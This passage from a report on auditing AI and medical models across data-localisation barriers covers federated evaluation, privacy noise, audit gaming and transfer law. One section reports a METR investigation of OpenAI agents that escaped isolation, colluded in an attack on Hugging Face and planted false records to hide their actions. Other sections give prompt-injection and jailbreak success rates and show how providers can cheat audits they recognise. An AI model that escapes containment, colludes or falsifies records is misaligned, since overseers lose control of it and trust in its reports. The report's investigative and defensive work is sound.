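The "data" in these experiments were queries to the model, and no probe used its training records. Goyal and colleagues list training data among the resources that later studies could add. Their results therefore cannot show that auditors lose nothing by working without it. They also cite an auditing game in which a team with a language model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to ordinary queries did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, its success does not show how much the training data contributed.

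Queries were also unusually easy to obtain in the fairness experiments, because the researchers generated the inputs artificially. The regulator needs a real scan for every query, along with a confirmed diagnosis. Measuring a gap in average predictions does not require diagnoses, because it only compares how often a model gives a positive prediction for two groups.

The regulator may not need the hospitals' archives to get these scans. Clinics in its own country use old scanners and see the affected patients, so in time they could supply test cases that resemble the failures better than anything Hospital C holds. Localisation is a more serious obstacle when the condition or affected group is rare. A small country might record only a handful of suitable cases a year, and the only collection large enough for a test could be in a country that restricts data exports.

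Some of those countries will release records if the holder first removes identifying details. In *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of algorithms used to make decisions about people, such as one that advises on parole, and compared the findings under different privacy protections to see how such changes affect an audit.

Statistics for whole groups worked fairly well. Auditors could measure fairness accurately on a range of metrics even when the data holder added random noise to the statistics under differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change a published result. However, they could not investigate why a gap between groups existed or divide people into groups other than those the holder had chosen.

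Noise also distorts miss rates more for small groups than for large ones. If a model misses 100 of 1,000 tumours and the noise changes the count by 5, the reported miss rate changes from 10% to 9.5% or 10.5%. If it misses 4 of 20 tumours in images from old scanners, the same noise could raise the reported rate from 20% to 45%, or make the reported count negative.

Zaccour and colleagues found that auditors with comprehensive individual records were very unlikely to understate or overstate a disparity, while those with incomplete records were more likely to understate it. Suppose a foreign archive sends the regulator nine tumours from new scanners for every one from an old scanner, but deletes the field that identifies the machine. With the miss rates above, the regulator would find that the model misses 11% of tumours, but could not tell that it misses them twice as often on old scanners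 as on new ones.

Audits based on incomplete data tend to understate disparities, so Zaccour and colleagues argue that a worrying disparity should be taken seriously even when the data are imperfect. By the same logic, a reassuring result from incomplete records is weak evidence that a model is fair. Synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones, were worse still because they tended to hide the disparities the auditors were looking for.

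Zaccour and colleagues recommend publishing group statistics and giving auditors secure remote access to complete records. Remote access would solve little under a law like China's, which treats viewing covered data from abroad as an export. Sending the test to the hospitals would avoid that problem, but auditors would have to rely on hospital staff to run it.

### A foreign model that anyone can download

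A government can sometimes test a foreign model without requesting any data from abroad. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Department of Commerce, reported results for three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private.

DeepSeek and American models differed most in security. CAISI tested whether malicious instructions could divert AI agents from the tasks their users had given them. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for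 the American models.

In April 2026, CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on rented cloud processors. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models about two months old, but CAISI's tests put it about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

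CAISI reached this conclusion with its own test questions, and China's restrictions on exporting data did not prevent this. But access to the training data would have helped explain the discrepancy. DeepSeek may have reported the benchmarks on which its model did best, or public test questions may have leaked into the training set and inflated the scores. The evaluation could not distinguish between these explanations.

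CAISI is not neutral. Its 2025 announcement quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates", and the government instructed it in the AI Action Plan to assess "adversary" systems. But anyone with enough hardware can download the same weights and repeat the public tests, a protection against bias that few audits offer.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers another Chinese company's model, warns that this method could give different results from tests of the companies' online services, especially on security and safeguards. CAISI downloaded the weights of the Z.ai and DeepSeek models and ran them on its own servers, without querying either company's service. In the safeguard tests, the American models kept their companies' additional filters, while the Chinese models had none. The results fairly represent what someone gets by downloading a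 Chinese model, but may not represent what a user of the company's app gets.

The same assessment shows that auditing a domestic model can require more cooperation from its developer than auditing a foreign one. To measure the full abilities of leading American models, including GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, CAISI used versions with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers could not obtain. It needed only a public download to assess GLM-5.2.

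Many governments worried mainly about DeepSeek's app. According to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked the app or banned it from government devices because of how the company handles data. An auditor could not learn where the app stores what people type, or who can read it, by running the model's weights.

The weights also leave most questions about training data unanswered. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that developers who publish weights rarely publish the data and code behind them. DeepSeek has disclosed that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but it denies deliberately adding such text in the final phase of pre-training. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* says the company does not make clear which material it crawled itself and which came from existing public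 datasets. An auditor might find hints by testing the model, such as passages it can recite, but would need the company's records to check its account.

### When the company can see the test

Most commercial models are available only through the developer's service, so an auditor has to trust that the service answers test queries as it would answer anyone else's. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated how little a company would have to change to pass a fairness test that it recognised:

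**Changed answers ≥ (true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group**

If an auditor sends 400 queries, split evenly between two groups, and the gap between the groups exceeds the limit by 0.01, the company needs to change only two answers (0.01 × 200) to bring the gap down to the limit. The auditor could include queries to which it already knows the model's unaltered answers. But if 20 of the 400 queries were such checks, the auditor would have only about a 10% chance of catching at least one of the changes, even if the company could not recognise the checks.

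Godinot and colleagues propose making the company answer many more queries than the auditor intends to use, with cryptography hiding which ones are part of the audit. A company that wanted to cheat would then have to falsify far more answers, which would make it easier to catch.

Meta's handling of fraudulent advertisements in Japan shows how a company can use its knowledge of a regulator's searches to make violations harder to find. According to a Reuters investigation published by Carrier Management (2025) and based on internal documents, Japanese regulators were looking for scams in Meta's Ad Library, a public database of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for most, repeatedly ran those searches, and deleted the scams they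 found. The documents describe the aim as making such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

By the end of the campaign, Meta's staff were finding fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator praised the decline, and Japan did not introduce the verification rule. Meta later added the method to a "global playbook" for use in other markets, including the United States, India and Europe. The company denies misleading anyone. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that it removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library, so fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams overall.

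Stone is right about the advertisements that Meta deleted, but the regulators were using their searches as a sample, and a sample is informative only if the company treats the rest of its advertisements the same way. The Ad Library is a database, not an AI model, but an auditor who sent a predictable set of test scans to the company behind the lung model would face the same problem. Anyone could run the regulators' searches, so the location of the data made no difference.

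Location did matter in another part of the same investigation. After Taiwan required Meta to verify advertisers, fraudulent advertisements decreased there, but Meta's experiments showed that its algorithms displayed the blocked advertisements more often to users in other countries. An auditor with only Taiwanese records would have reported a success. Critics of localisation need cases like this, but this one does not show that a localisation law hid anything, because Meta had all the records and could see the shift itself.

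### An investigation inside the developer's offices

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach did not require access to data across a border either. Two of the three investigators worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits in July and August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate during a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages. Some 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

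The investigators could request records but could not search OpenAI's systems. At first the company gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR raised concerns about gaps, and on the third visit OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196, for a total of about 1,300 distinct transcripts. The investigators substantially revised their report as a result. If they had left after the two days originally planned, they would have based their report on a much narrower selection made by the company under investigation.

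OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, so neither the investigators nor its own researchers could query it. CAISI, by contrast, had a copy of a Chinese model's weights and could run as many tests as it liked on its own servers. For testing behaviour, having the weights was more useful than working on site at the developer.

Computing power was another constraint. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long, so the investigators assigned most of the reading to AI agents. OpenAI raised their usage limit tenfold and provided the roughly $400,000 of free credits they used. But the reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the unauthorised collaboration. METR found that these agents made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and it could not rule out that they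 had deliberately misled the investigators. More than 7% of the transcripts also contained false records, which the agents under investigation had planted while testing ways to disguise their actions, though the cases METR found were small and easy to spot.

OpenAI used its right to redact parts of the report and limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to thirty snippets. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also admits that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in.

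The seven agreed questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had received, what they did and why, whether they concealed their actions or worked together, and whether the test had encouraged them. OpenAI added the last question. The agreed scope did not include how the behaviour arose during training, so the investigators could not have pursued that no matter how many transcripts they received.

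## Testing a model at the places that hold the data

METR's investigators travelled to OpenAI's offices because the records were there. With federated evaluation, an auditor can instead send the test to the hospitals that hold the data and get back only the scores. The method does not depend on how the developer trained the model, so an auditor can also use it on a model trained on pooled records in a single data centre.

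### How the test reaches the hospitals

The non-profit MLCommons designed MedPerf, an open platform for tests of this kind. In *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023) explain that each test is written by a committee, which may include regulators, doctors or patient groups. The committee decides which patients the test covers, how hospitals should label their scans and how to score the models.

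Each hospital then downloads three programs. The data preparation program converts the scans to a common format, looks for corrupted files and calculates summary statistics. The model program produces predictions, and the scoring program compares them with the hospital's labels and writes the results to a file. All three come in software containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run on different computers. Hospital staff review the results file, and it goes to MedPerf's server only if they approve. The server records which datasets the hospitals have registered, which models they have tested on them and how the models scored, but it keeps no scans.

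If the regulator investigating the lung model used this system, it would have to take something on trust at every step:

| Step | What the hospital does | What the regulator has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | Selects scans that meet the written criteria | Staff did not leave out difficult patients |
| Labelling | Marks the tumours, following the written method | The diagnoses are correct |
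| Preparing the data | Runs the preparation program | The scans are genuine (the program can find a corrupted file but not a wrong diagnosis) |
| Running the test | Runs the model and the scoring program | Staff used the right versions on the registered scans |
| Returning the scores | Approves the upload | Nobody altered the file, and any missing score has an innocent explanation |

MedPerf's developers plan to support hardware attestation, which could show that a hospital ran the right programs.

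Karargyris and colleagues consider the risk to patients much lower in this kind of testing than in federated training, because a score reveals far less than a model update and the hospital can run the test without a live network connection. The developer takes a different risk, because each hospital receives a working copy of its model. A company that refused to hand over copies could offer access through its online service, an option MedPerf's developers also want to support. But the hospital would then have to send its scans to the company, which a localisation law might forbid if the company's servers were abroad.

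### A brain-tumour test at 32 institutions

MedPerf's main trial was the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, a research competition. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 2022 round. The models had to outline glioblastomas, an aggressive type of brain tumour, on MRI scans. Thirty-two institutions on six continents tested 41 models on 2,625 cases in total, and 24 of the institutions had contributed no training data. The developers had trained all 41 models on pooled scans, so this part of the competition used federated evaluation without federated training.

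The organisers compared each model's outline with one that experts at the institution had approved, using the Dice score:

**Dice = 2 × overlap / (size of the model's outline + size of the experts' outline)**

If the experts mark 100 cubic millimetres and the model marks 80, of which 72 are inside the experts' outline, the score is 144/180, or 0.80. A perfect match scores 1. When different experts outline the same tumours, their agreement averages about 0.83.

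The models did well by that standard. The top-ranked model had a median score above 0.9 at most institutions, but scores were noticeably lower at several others, mainly for the core of the tumour and the part that brightens with contrast dye. The model also failed on individual scans at institutions that had supplied some of its training data, so unfamiliar hospitals don't fully explain the poor results. The best models had similar scores at any one institution, but scores varied far more between institutions. A hospital choosing between the leading models would therefore have learned more from testing them on its own patients than from the overall ranking.

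Pooling the results can hide a failure at a small site, as in the earlier example of Hospital C. The effect is stronger when there are more sites. Suppose nine sites test a model on 100 cases each, and it gets 92 right at every site. At a tenth site, it gets only 10 of 20 cases right. Its pooled accuracy is 838 of 920 cases, or 91.1%, less than one percentage point below its accuracy at the other nine sites. Giving each site equal weight lowers the average to 87.8%, but ten sites that each scored close to 88% could produce the same average.

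Twenty cases are enough to show that something is wrong at the tenth site, because a model that was 92% accurate would get 10 or fewer of them right about once in a million tries. But twenty cases are too few to measure the problem precisely. The true accuracy at that site could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

The FeTS organisers gave every institution equal weight in their ranking and published separate scores for each. But they could not open the images at the institutions where models did badly, and they had little information about the scanners or patients there. They looked for typical mistakes in the cases they held centrally. In some, the top-ranked model had mistaken signs of another disease for swelling around the tumour, and in others it had missed a small growth separate from the main one. It is unknown whether the same mistakes explain the low scores elsewhere.

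After the competition, 16 institutions were able to share 1,201 of the test cases. One of the organisers checked the experts' outlines by eye and found major errors in 125 cases (10.4%). Some outlines were empty or badly drawn, some scans were duplicates, and in 43 cases the experts had labelled blood as tumour. Removing the faulty cases did not significantly change the results. Zenk and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data contain some of the same errors, which the models may have learned to repeat. More than half of the test cases never left the institutions, so nobody outside has checked those labels.

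The labels may also have favoured the models. To save work, the organisers gave institutions a tool that used existing tumour models to draw a first outline, which local experts then corrected. Many of the competing models were similar in design to one of the models in the tool. If an expert accepted a doubtful outline that was wrong, a competing model could have received credit for making the same mistake.

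Running all 41 models on 100 patients took only 86 hours on a single graphics processor. Setting up the software took several weeks, because the institutions had different hardware and the organisers had to solve problems by email and video call. Some IT departments did not allow Docker, the container software that the competitors had used, so the organisers converted every model to another format. Even so, five institutions tested only some of the models, mostly because of incompatible graphics processors. An auditor might easily assume that a hospital with missing results was withholding bad ones.

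### Monitoring a model without diagnoses

A hospital that uses a model every day may not have confirmed diagnoses soon enough to score it. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried to detect problems without confirmed diagnoses. They installed monitoring software at two NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in the UK, and used it to monitor two commercial products that read chest X-rays. The study simulated daily use with old X-rays, 898 at one trust and 564 at the other. The X-rays stayed at the trusts, and only summary results went to a central dashboard. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the monitoring software.

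FAMOS monitored the images, the products' answers and how often clinicians agreed with those answers. At the first trust, it flagged 78 of the 898 images as unusual, and about 90% of those had a real quality problem, such as a badly positioned patient. The researchers set the threshold to flag just under a tenth of almost any collection, so the number flagged is not very informative by itself.

To monitor the products' answers, FAMOS estimated how likely each X-ray was to receive a positive result, given the patient's age and sex. It then kept a running total of the evidence that the odds of a positive result had doubled:

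**Positive result: add ln(2 / (1 + p)). Negative result: subtract ln(1 + p).**

Here p is the expected probability of a positive result. If p is 0.1, a positive result adds about 0.60 to the total and a negative one subtracts about 0.10. The total tends to fall when one X-ray in ten is positive and to rise when two in ten are. A similar total tracked whether the odds had halved.

Most findings were stable. One product began reporting one type of lung opacity more often and two abnormalities of the aorta less often, while the other reported more masses in the centre of the chest. Neither company updated its product during the study, so the cause must have been a change in the patients or images, or chance. Chance is a serious possibility because the researchers ran many tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate.

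Four clinicians at each trust also reviewed 180 X-rays over ten sessions and accepted or rejected the product's answers. Their agreement with the product did not change at the first trust, but at the second it rose from about 70% to 83%, according to the researchers' statistical model. Without confirmed diagnoses, Luis and colleagues could not tell whether the clinicians had become too trusting or had learned when the product was reliable.

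The same gap would limit FAMOS in the lung case. If the model had missed tumours in images from old scanners since its first day in the clinics, its answers would have looked stable. The image monitor might have flagged those images as unusual, but only if they were a small minority.

The study also lost some evidence because the software deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days and the researchers extracted the second trust's data too late. They could report on the images and the products' outputs at only one of the two trusts, although the clinicians' reviews survived at both. There was no central copy because the raw data had never left the trust, though neither a localisation law nor federated training required the deletion. Luis and colleagues recommend longer retention and automatic archiving, both of which an auditor will need if they arrive months after the first complaint.

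### The hospital's control over the test

The main objection to federated evaluation is that the organisation hosting the test also chooses and labels the cases, and may have reasons to want a good result. Hospital C, for example, helped to build the lung model, may earn money from its sales and would be embarrassed if its labels turned out to be the problem.

Suppose Hospital C has 100 confirmed tumours and the model finds 70 of them. If staff exclude 20 of the missed tumours because the images are poor, the model's detection rate rises from 70% to 87.5%. Staff could do this honestly, since excluding poor images sounds reasonable. But the rule would remove many of the scans from old machines, which are the scans the regulator most needs.

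The objection would still apply if the hospital sent its scans to the regulator, because the hospital would have selected and labelled them. But the regulator could then hire radiologists to read the scans again. Supporters of federated evaluation therefore need some way to check cases that stay at the hospital.

A committee can set the rules for excluding scans before anyone sees the scores, and require hospitals to report how many they exclude. It can also send the same sample cases to every hospital. The FeTS organisers did this with a reference model before the main test, to find installation faults. Sample cases with known answers would show whether a hospital had set up the programs correctly, but not whether its own labels were correct.

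Zenk and colleagues found a shortcut for finding major labelling errors. They ranked the shared FeTS cases by how well the experts' outlines matched those of a strong model. The lowest-scoring fifth contained 54.4% of the cases with major labelling errors. If Hospital C's 1,000 scans had the same error rate, a radiologist who re-read the 200 with the worst match would find about 57 of the 104 errors, compared with about 21 in a random 200. The hospital could produce the list without releasing any images, but an outside radiologist would still need to visit or view the scans remotely.

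The shortcut fails when the model has learned the staff's mistakes, because the misread scans would then be at the bottom of the list for re-reading. To catch these mistakes, the auditor should also have someone re-read a random sample of scans.

### Access to records under the European Health Data Space

In the EU, some auditors will eventually be able to examine health records directly. The European Health Data Space regulation, signed in February 2025, creates a system for using these records in research and public policy, and its permitted purposes include testing and evaluating algorithms. An applicant needs a permit from a health data access body, a public authority that obtains the records from hospitals and provides them in a "secure processing environment". The applicant can analyse the records there, but can download only results that the authority has reviewed and that contain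 no personal data.

This would give the lung model's regulator more than MedPerf does. If the regulator had a permit for individual records, without names or other direct identifiers, its radiologists could look at the scans, correct the labels and see which tumours the model missed. The regulator would still need a copy of the model, and the environment would need enough computing power to run it. The European Commission has until 26 March 2027 to set the technical requirements, including the tools users will have.

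Public bodies with a legal mandate in public health can use a faster procedure for certain purposes. The authority must decide on their applications within two months, or three if necessary. It then requests the records from the hospitals and, after receiving them, normally has two more months to provide them to the applicant. Applicants can also ask for statistics alone, which the authority calculates. From these statistics, the regulator could learn the model's miss rate but could not check the diagnoses on which it is based.

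A country may let a hospital become a "trusted health data holder", which runs its own secure environment and recommends whether to approve each application to use its data. Hospital C could therefore recommend refusing an audit that might embarrass it, but the public authority would make the final decision.

Datasets collected with public funding must carry a quality label that covers their accuracy, completeness and checks for bias. The data holder applies the label, and the authority can revoke it if the dataset does not meet the standard. Patients can opt out of having their records used, with some exceptions, so a hospital's dataset may not represent everyone it treats, even if the hospital labels it honestly.

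The public authorities and trusted holders must also store and process personal health data in the EU, or in a country whose data protection the European Commission has found adequate. During the negotiations, the Council of the European Union called this a "data localisation requirement". Like the Reserve Bank of India's order, it restricts where the data can be kept, but it comes with a procedure for outsiders to apply to use them.

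That procedure mainly serves applicants within the EU. An auditor from another country can apply only if the Commission has formally recognised that country. The Commission can recognise a country that gives EU applicants access to its own health data on terms no stricter than the EU's, or one that joins the EU's cross-border network, which will not be open to non-EU countries until 26 March 2035. Most of the rules on research access apply from 26 March 2029, and some categories of data follow two years later. If the lung model's regulator is outside the EU, it may have to wait years for access to a European hospital's records, and may never get it.

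### Pooling results from several auditors

Auditors in different countries can also combine their results without exchanging records. Each could test the lung model on scans from its own country and share only the counts. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, developed a method of this kind for language models that sort text into categories. Every auditor reports four numbers: how many queries it sent about each of two groups, and how many of those got a positive answer. The pooled gap between the groups is:

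**Gap = (Σa / ΣA) − (Σb / ΣB)**

Here A and B are the numbers of queries each auditor makes about the two groups, a and b are the numbers of positive answers, and Σ is the sum over all auditors. The result is exactly what one auditor would calculate from all the queries together.

Averaging the auditors' separate gaps can give a very different answer, as these made-up figures show:

| | Group A, positive answers | Group B, positive answers | Gap |
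|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor 1 | 45 of 90 (50%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 0 |
| Auditor 2 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 9 of 90 (10%) | 0 |
| Pooled | 46 of 100 (46%) | 14 of 100 (14%) | 0.32 |

Neither auditor sees a gap, but group A gets positive answers far more often overall because most of its cases come from the place where positive answers are common. In medicine, that place might have more sick patients. A regulator would need both the pooled and separate figures to judge whether the model was at fault.

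The method depends on auditors reporting honest counts, and an auditor who secretly works for the developer could report false ones. Biswas and colleagues tested this with a model that flags toxic comments. It flagged 44% of comments that mentioned Muslims and 21% of those that mentioned Christians, a gap of 23 percentage points, and they counted a gap of up to 5 points as fair. When two dishonest auditors joined 20 honest ones and reported large batches of invented, harmless comments about Muslims, the pooled gap shrank enough for the model to pass.

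Ignoring unusual reports is a poor defence, because an honest auditor whose cases come from an unusual population will also submit unusual reports, and those cases may be the ones that reveal a fault.

AUDITOPUS, the system that Biswas and colleagues propose, instead compares each auditor's reports with that auditor's own earlier ones. The audit runs in rounds of 300 queries per auditor. An honest auditor draws every round from the same collection, so its results should vary only by chance. A dishonest one has to keep changing its numbers to cancel out what the others report. After the first round, each new report gets this weight:

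**Weight = 1 / (1 + S)²**

S is roughly the number of standard deviations between the new report and the auditor's past results, capped at 8. A report's weight falls from 1/4 at S = 1 to 1/81 at S = 8.

Biswas and colleagues tested the defence on a model that guesses people's occupations from short biographies, with 20 honest auditors and between 1 and 19 dishonest ones. Without any defence, the dishonest auditors made an unfair model pass in 97% of the audits. Taking the median of the auditors' results reduced this to 24%, and AUDITOPUS reduced it to 3%. All the remaining failures involved the smallest of the three gaps tested, 0.063, which is only just outside the limit. With 19 dishonest auditors, a model with that gap passed in 20% of the audits.

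These results assume that the developer cannot recognise the auditors' queries, that the dishonest auditors do not coordinate, and that they change their numbers from round to round. An auditor that invented one set of rates and repeated it every round would look consistent. Biswas and colleagues reply that such an auditor could no longer adjust its numbers to cancel the honest reports. But a developer that had measured its model's true gap could tell the auditor in advance roughly which rates to report, so the auditor might not need to adjust them.

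Consistency is an even weaker check on diagnoses. Biswas and colleagues note that their method can also compare error rates if the auditors know the correct answers. For the lung model, each auditor would depend on the labels at its local hospitals. Reports based on Hospital C's labels could be wrong in the same way every round and still keep nearly all their influence on the result.

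## Reproducing results when the data cannot cross a border

An auditor who doubts a reported result can rerun the test with the same code and data, repeat it on other data, or retrain the model from the original records. Suppose the company behind the lung model reports that it finds 93% of tumours at Hospital B. A rerun would show whether the company reported the result correctly. A repeat on scans from the regulator's own clinics would show whether the model works as well on other patients. Retraining would show whether the company fully described how it built the model, because the same records and settings should produce much the same model.

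Localisation and federated training obstruct these checks in different ways:

| | Localisation | Federated training |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the test | Stops a foreign auditor who needs the records, but not one in the same country | Requires help from every site whose data the test used |
| Repeat it on other data | No obstacle, unless the only suitable records are abroad | No obstacle, because the auditor needs only the finished model |
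| Retrain the model | Stops a foreign auditor, but not a home regulator with access to all the records | Requires every site to take part again with the same records |

A repeat is therefore the easiest check to arrange. But if it gave a lower score, only a rerun at Hospital B could show whether the original 93% was correct.

### Health projects that stalled

Most of the detailed evidence on blocked transfers comes from medical research in Europe. Some foreign recipients cannot meet the GDPR's conditions for receiving data. ALLEA, EASAC and FEAM collected examples of blocked transfers for their 2021 report.

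Statens Serum Institut, a Danish government laboratory, supplied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with data and biological samples from a national birth cohort for a study of risk factors for type 2 diabetes. After the GDPR took effect in 2018, the institute decided that the samples could no longer lawfully stay in the United States. It asked for them back unless NIH joined the EU–US data agreement of the time or signed the European Commission's standard contract terms. NIH could do neither, because the agreement was only for organisations under certain US regulators and the contract terms conflicted with US law. The institute then refused to send more data, and the research could not continue. A recall like this could prevent even the original team from rerunning its analysis.

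Two groups studying the genetics of Alzheimer's disease, one in the EU and one at the University of Pennsylvania, could not pool their datasets. Robert Eiss, an adviser at NIH, describes the usual workaround in GA4GH's *Navigating international data transfers under GDPR* (2021). Each group runs an identical analysis on its own data, and they combine only the summaries. Eiss considers this more expensive and less informative than pooling, since it limits the questions researchers can ask. An auditor who wanted to rerun such a study would need both groups to repeat their analyses.

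Some American institutions refused the GDPR's terms partly because those terms allow audits. A study of two rare forms of ataxia, a disease that affects movement, had 20 sites in the United States and two in Europe. According to the academies, legal negotiations delayed it by almost two years. The researchers could not accept several clauses, including one that allowed a foreign body to audit their data systems. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, also objected to audits. He told Times Higher Education that the GDPR required agencies like his "to tolerate audits of our internal workings", which they could not do for a foreign country. Yet NIH wants to see its foreign partners' records every year, according to Science|Business' *European universities brace for mountain of bureaucracy*.

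The audit clause would matter if the lung model's regulator were a US federal agency, because the agency would have to let Europeans inspect its systems to receive patients' scans from a European hospital under the standard terms. A private auditing firm could readily agree to that inspection.

### What the figure of 5,000 counts

The academies' best-known statistic is less reliable than their individual cases. Their summary says that the GDPR "affected" more than 5,000 projects involving NIH and European countries in 2019, a claim repeated in Science|Business' *Data protections rules ‘harming EU leadership’ in health research, says report* (2021). But a later chapter says that about 5,000 such projects were under way in total. Nobody knew how many shared data, though the academies thought the proportion was "probably high". Another passage says the 5,000 collaborations were with just one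 part of NIH, the National Cancer Institute. All these passages cite the same 2019 presentation by Eiss.

Several contributors to the report described the figure more carefully that August. Bentzen, Castro and colleagues wrote in *Remove obstacles to sharing health data with researchers* that there were "about 5,000 collaborative projects", but did not say that the GDPR had affected them all. They also reported that legal problems had suspended or delayed at least 40 studies of cancer risk. That is less than 1% of 5,000, but it is a minimum for one field. The true number of affected projects is between 40 and 5,000, and the report gives no way to narrow that range.

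The European Parliament's research service concluded in 2019 that the GDPR's likely effect on transfers outside Europe was neither positive nor negative. The academies disagreed because of the cases they had collected. Many details of those cases came from an interview with one American researcher and from correspondence with Eiss, so the European institutions might have described some of the disputes differently. None of the cases was an audit of an AI model, but an auditor who needed the same records would have had to satisfy the same rules.

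### Why logging in from abroad counts as a transfer

A hospital could keep its records in its own country and let a foreign auditor examine them over a secure connection. Bentzen and colleagues point out that this is still an international transfer under the GDPR, even if the auditor never copies a file. China's rules treat viewing from abroad in much the same way.

The GDPR restricts exports to stop organisations from avoiding its protections by moving data to another country. An auditor who reads a scan on a screen in Chicago can photograph it or describe it to someone else, and a US authority could order the auditor to do so. The hospital's government would have little power to prevent this. Blocking downloads makes bulk copying harder, but it does not change which country's laws the auditor has to obey.

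Sending staff to Europe may not solve the problem either. The GDPR's transfer rules also cover international organisations, and Statens Serum Institut stopped sending data to the World Health Organization's cancer research agency even though the agency is in France. A foreign regulator that sent staff to a European hospital would need legal advice on whether the hospital was still disclosing records to a foreign body.

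It is safest if the auditor never sees the records. Bentzen and colleagues accept that privacy technologies can avoid the transfer rules if no personal data leave and nobody has remote access to them. Federated evaluation can meet both conditions, but a count of only a few patients can still identify someone. If Hospital C reports that the model missed one tumour in a patient over 90 in March, its staff and the patient's family may know who that was.

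Bentzen and colleagues also warn that researchers may leave out European studies if they can pool data from everywhere else but have to log in separately for Europe's. An auditor with a deadline might do the same, leaving the model unchecked on European patients.

### Transfers between the EU and the United States

Since July 2023, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework has allowed American companies to receive personal data from the EU without extra safeguards, provided they certify that they follow its principles. The EU's highest court struck down two earlier agreements, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of US surveillance laws. The current framework had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

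The framework may not last. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul it, but the court upheld it in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). His appeal is pending.

A second challenge arose in June 2026, when the US Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the framework, and EU law requires independent oversight of data protection. The privacy group noyb, founded by Max Schrems, who won the two earlier cases, wants the European Commission to withdraw its decision approving the framework. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* counts 259 references to the FTC in that decision. In July, the board of European data protection authorities asked the Commission to review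 the decision. EU and US officials said in November that the framework was not in danger. Schrems has been preparing another lawsuit but had not filed it by then.

Most of the public bodies and universities that might audit a medical model cannot use the framework. Epstein Becker Green's *European Commission adopts an adequacy decision* explains that it is open only to organisations under the FTC's authority, which generally excludes nonprofit hospitals and universities. Most US public bodies are also outside it, according to *Legal aspects of privacy-enhancing technologies in genome-wide association studies* (2024). A company could therefore use the framework to bring European scans to the United States and train a model on them, while a university that wanted to rerun the company's tests would need another legal basis. If the EU's highest court struck down the framework, the company would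 lose this advantage, but the university would still need another legal basis.

A private university can usually sign the standard contract terms, but federal agencies have fewer options. In 2020, NIH used the GDPR's public-interest exception to resume a 20-year diabetes project with a Finnish institute, though European regulators say the exception should not become routine. Eiss described the arrangement as the agency's only data-use agreement under the GDPR. Even willing partners face a long process. The *BRIDGE pilot study* (2026) consulted experts and produced a 30-step procedure for lawfully exchanging health data between the EU and the United States. The European Health Data Space may eventually offer some foreign auditors another route.

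The United States has also begun to restrict exports of health data. In *The US AI health data collision*, an Atlantic Council brief, Sherman (2026) explains that American policy on data flows used to be driven by commerce, consumer protection and European criticism, and that fear of access by China and other adversaries is more recent. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted commercial deals that would give China, Russia, Iran and several other countries access to large collections of Americans' health data, even if names are removed. For most health data, the restrictions apply to collections covering more than 10,000 people. NIH has also barred institutions in those countries from its controlled-access databases. A Chinese team that wanted to rerun an American developer's test on the original patients' data might be unable to get the records lawfully, just as an American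 team might be unable to get records from China.

### Running the same analysis at every site

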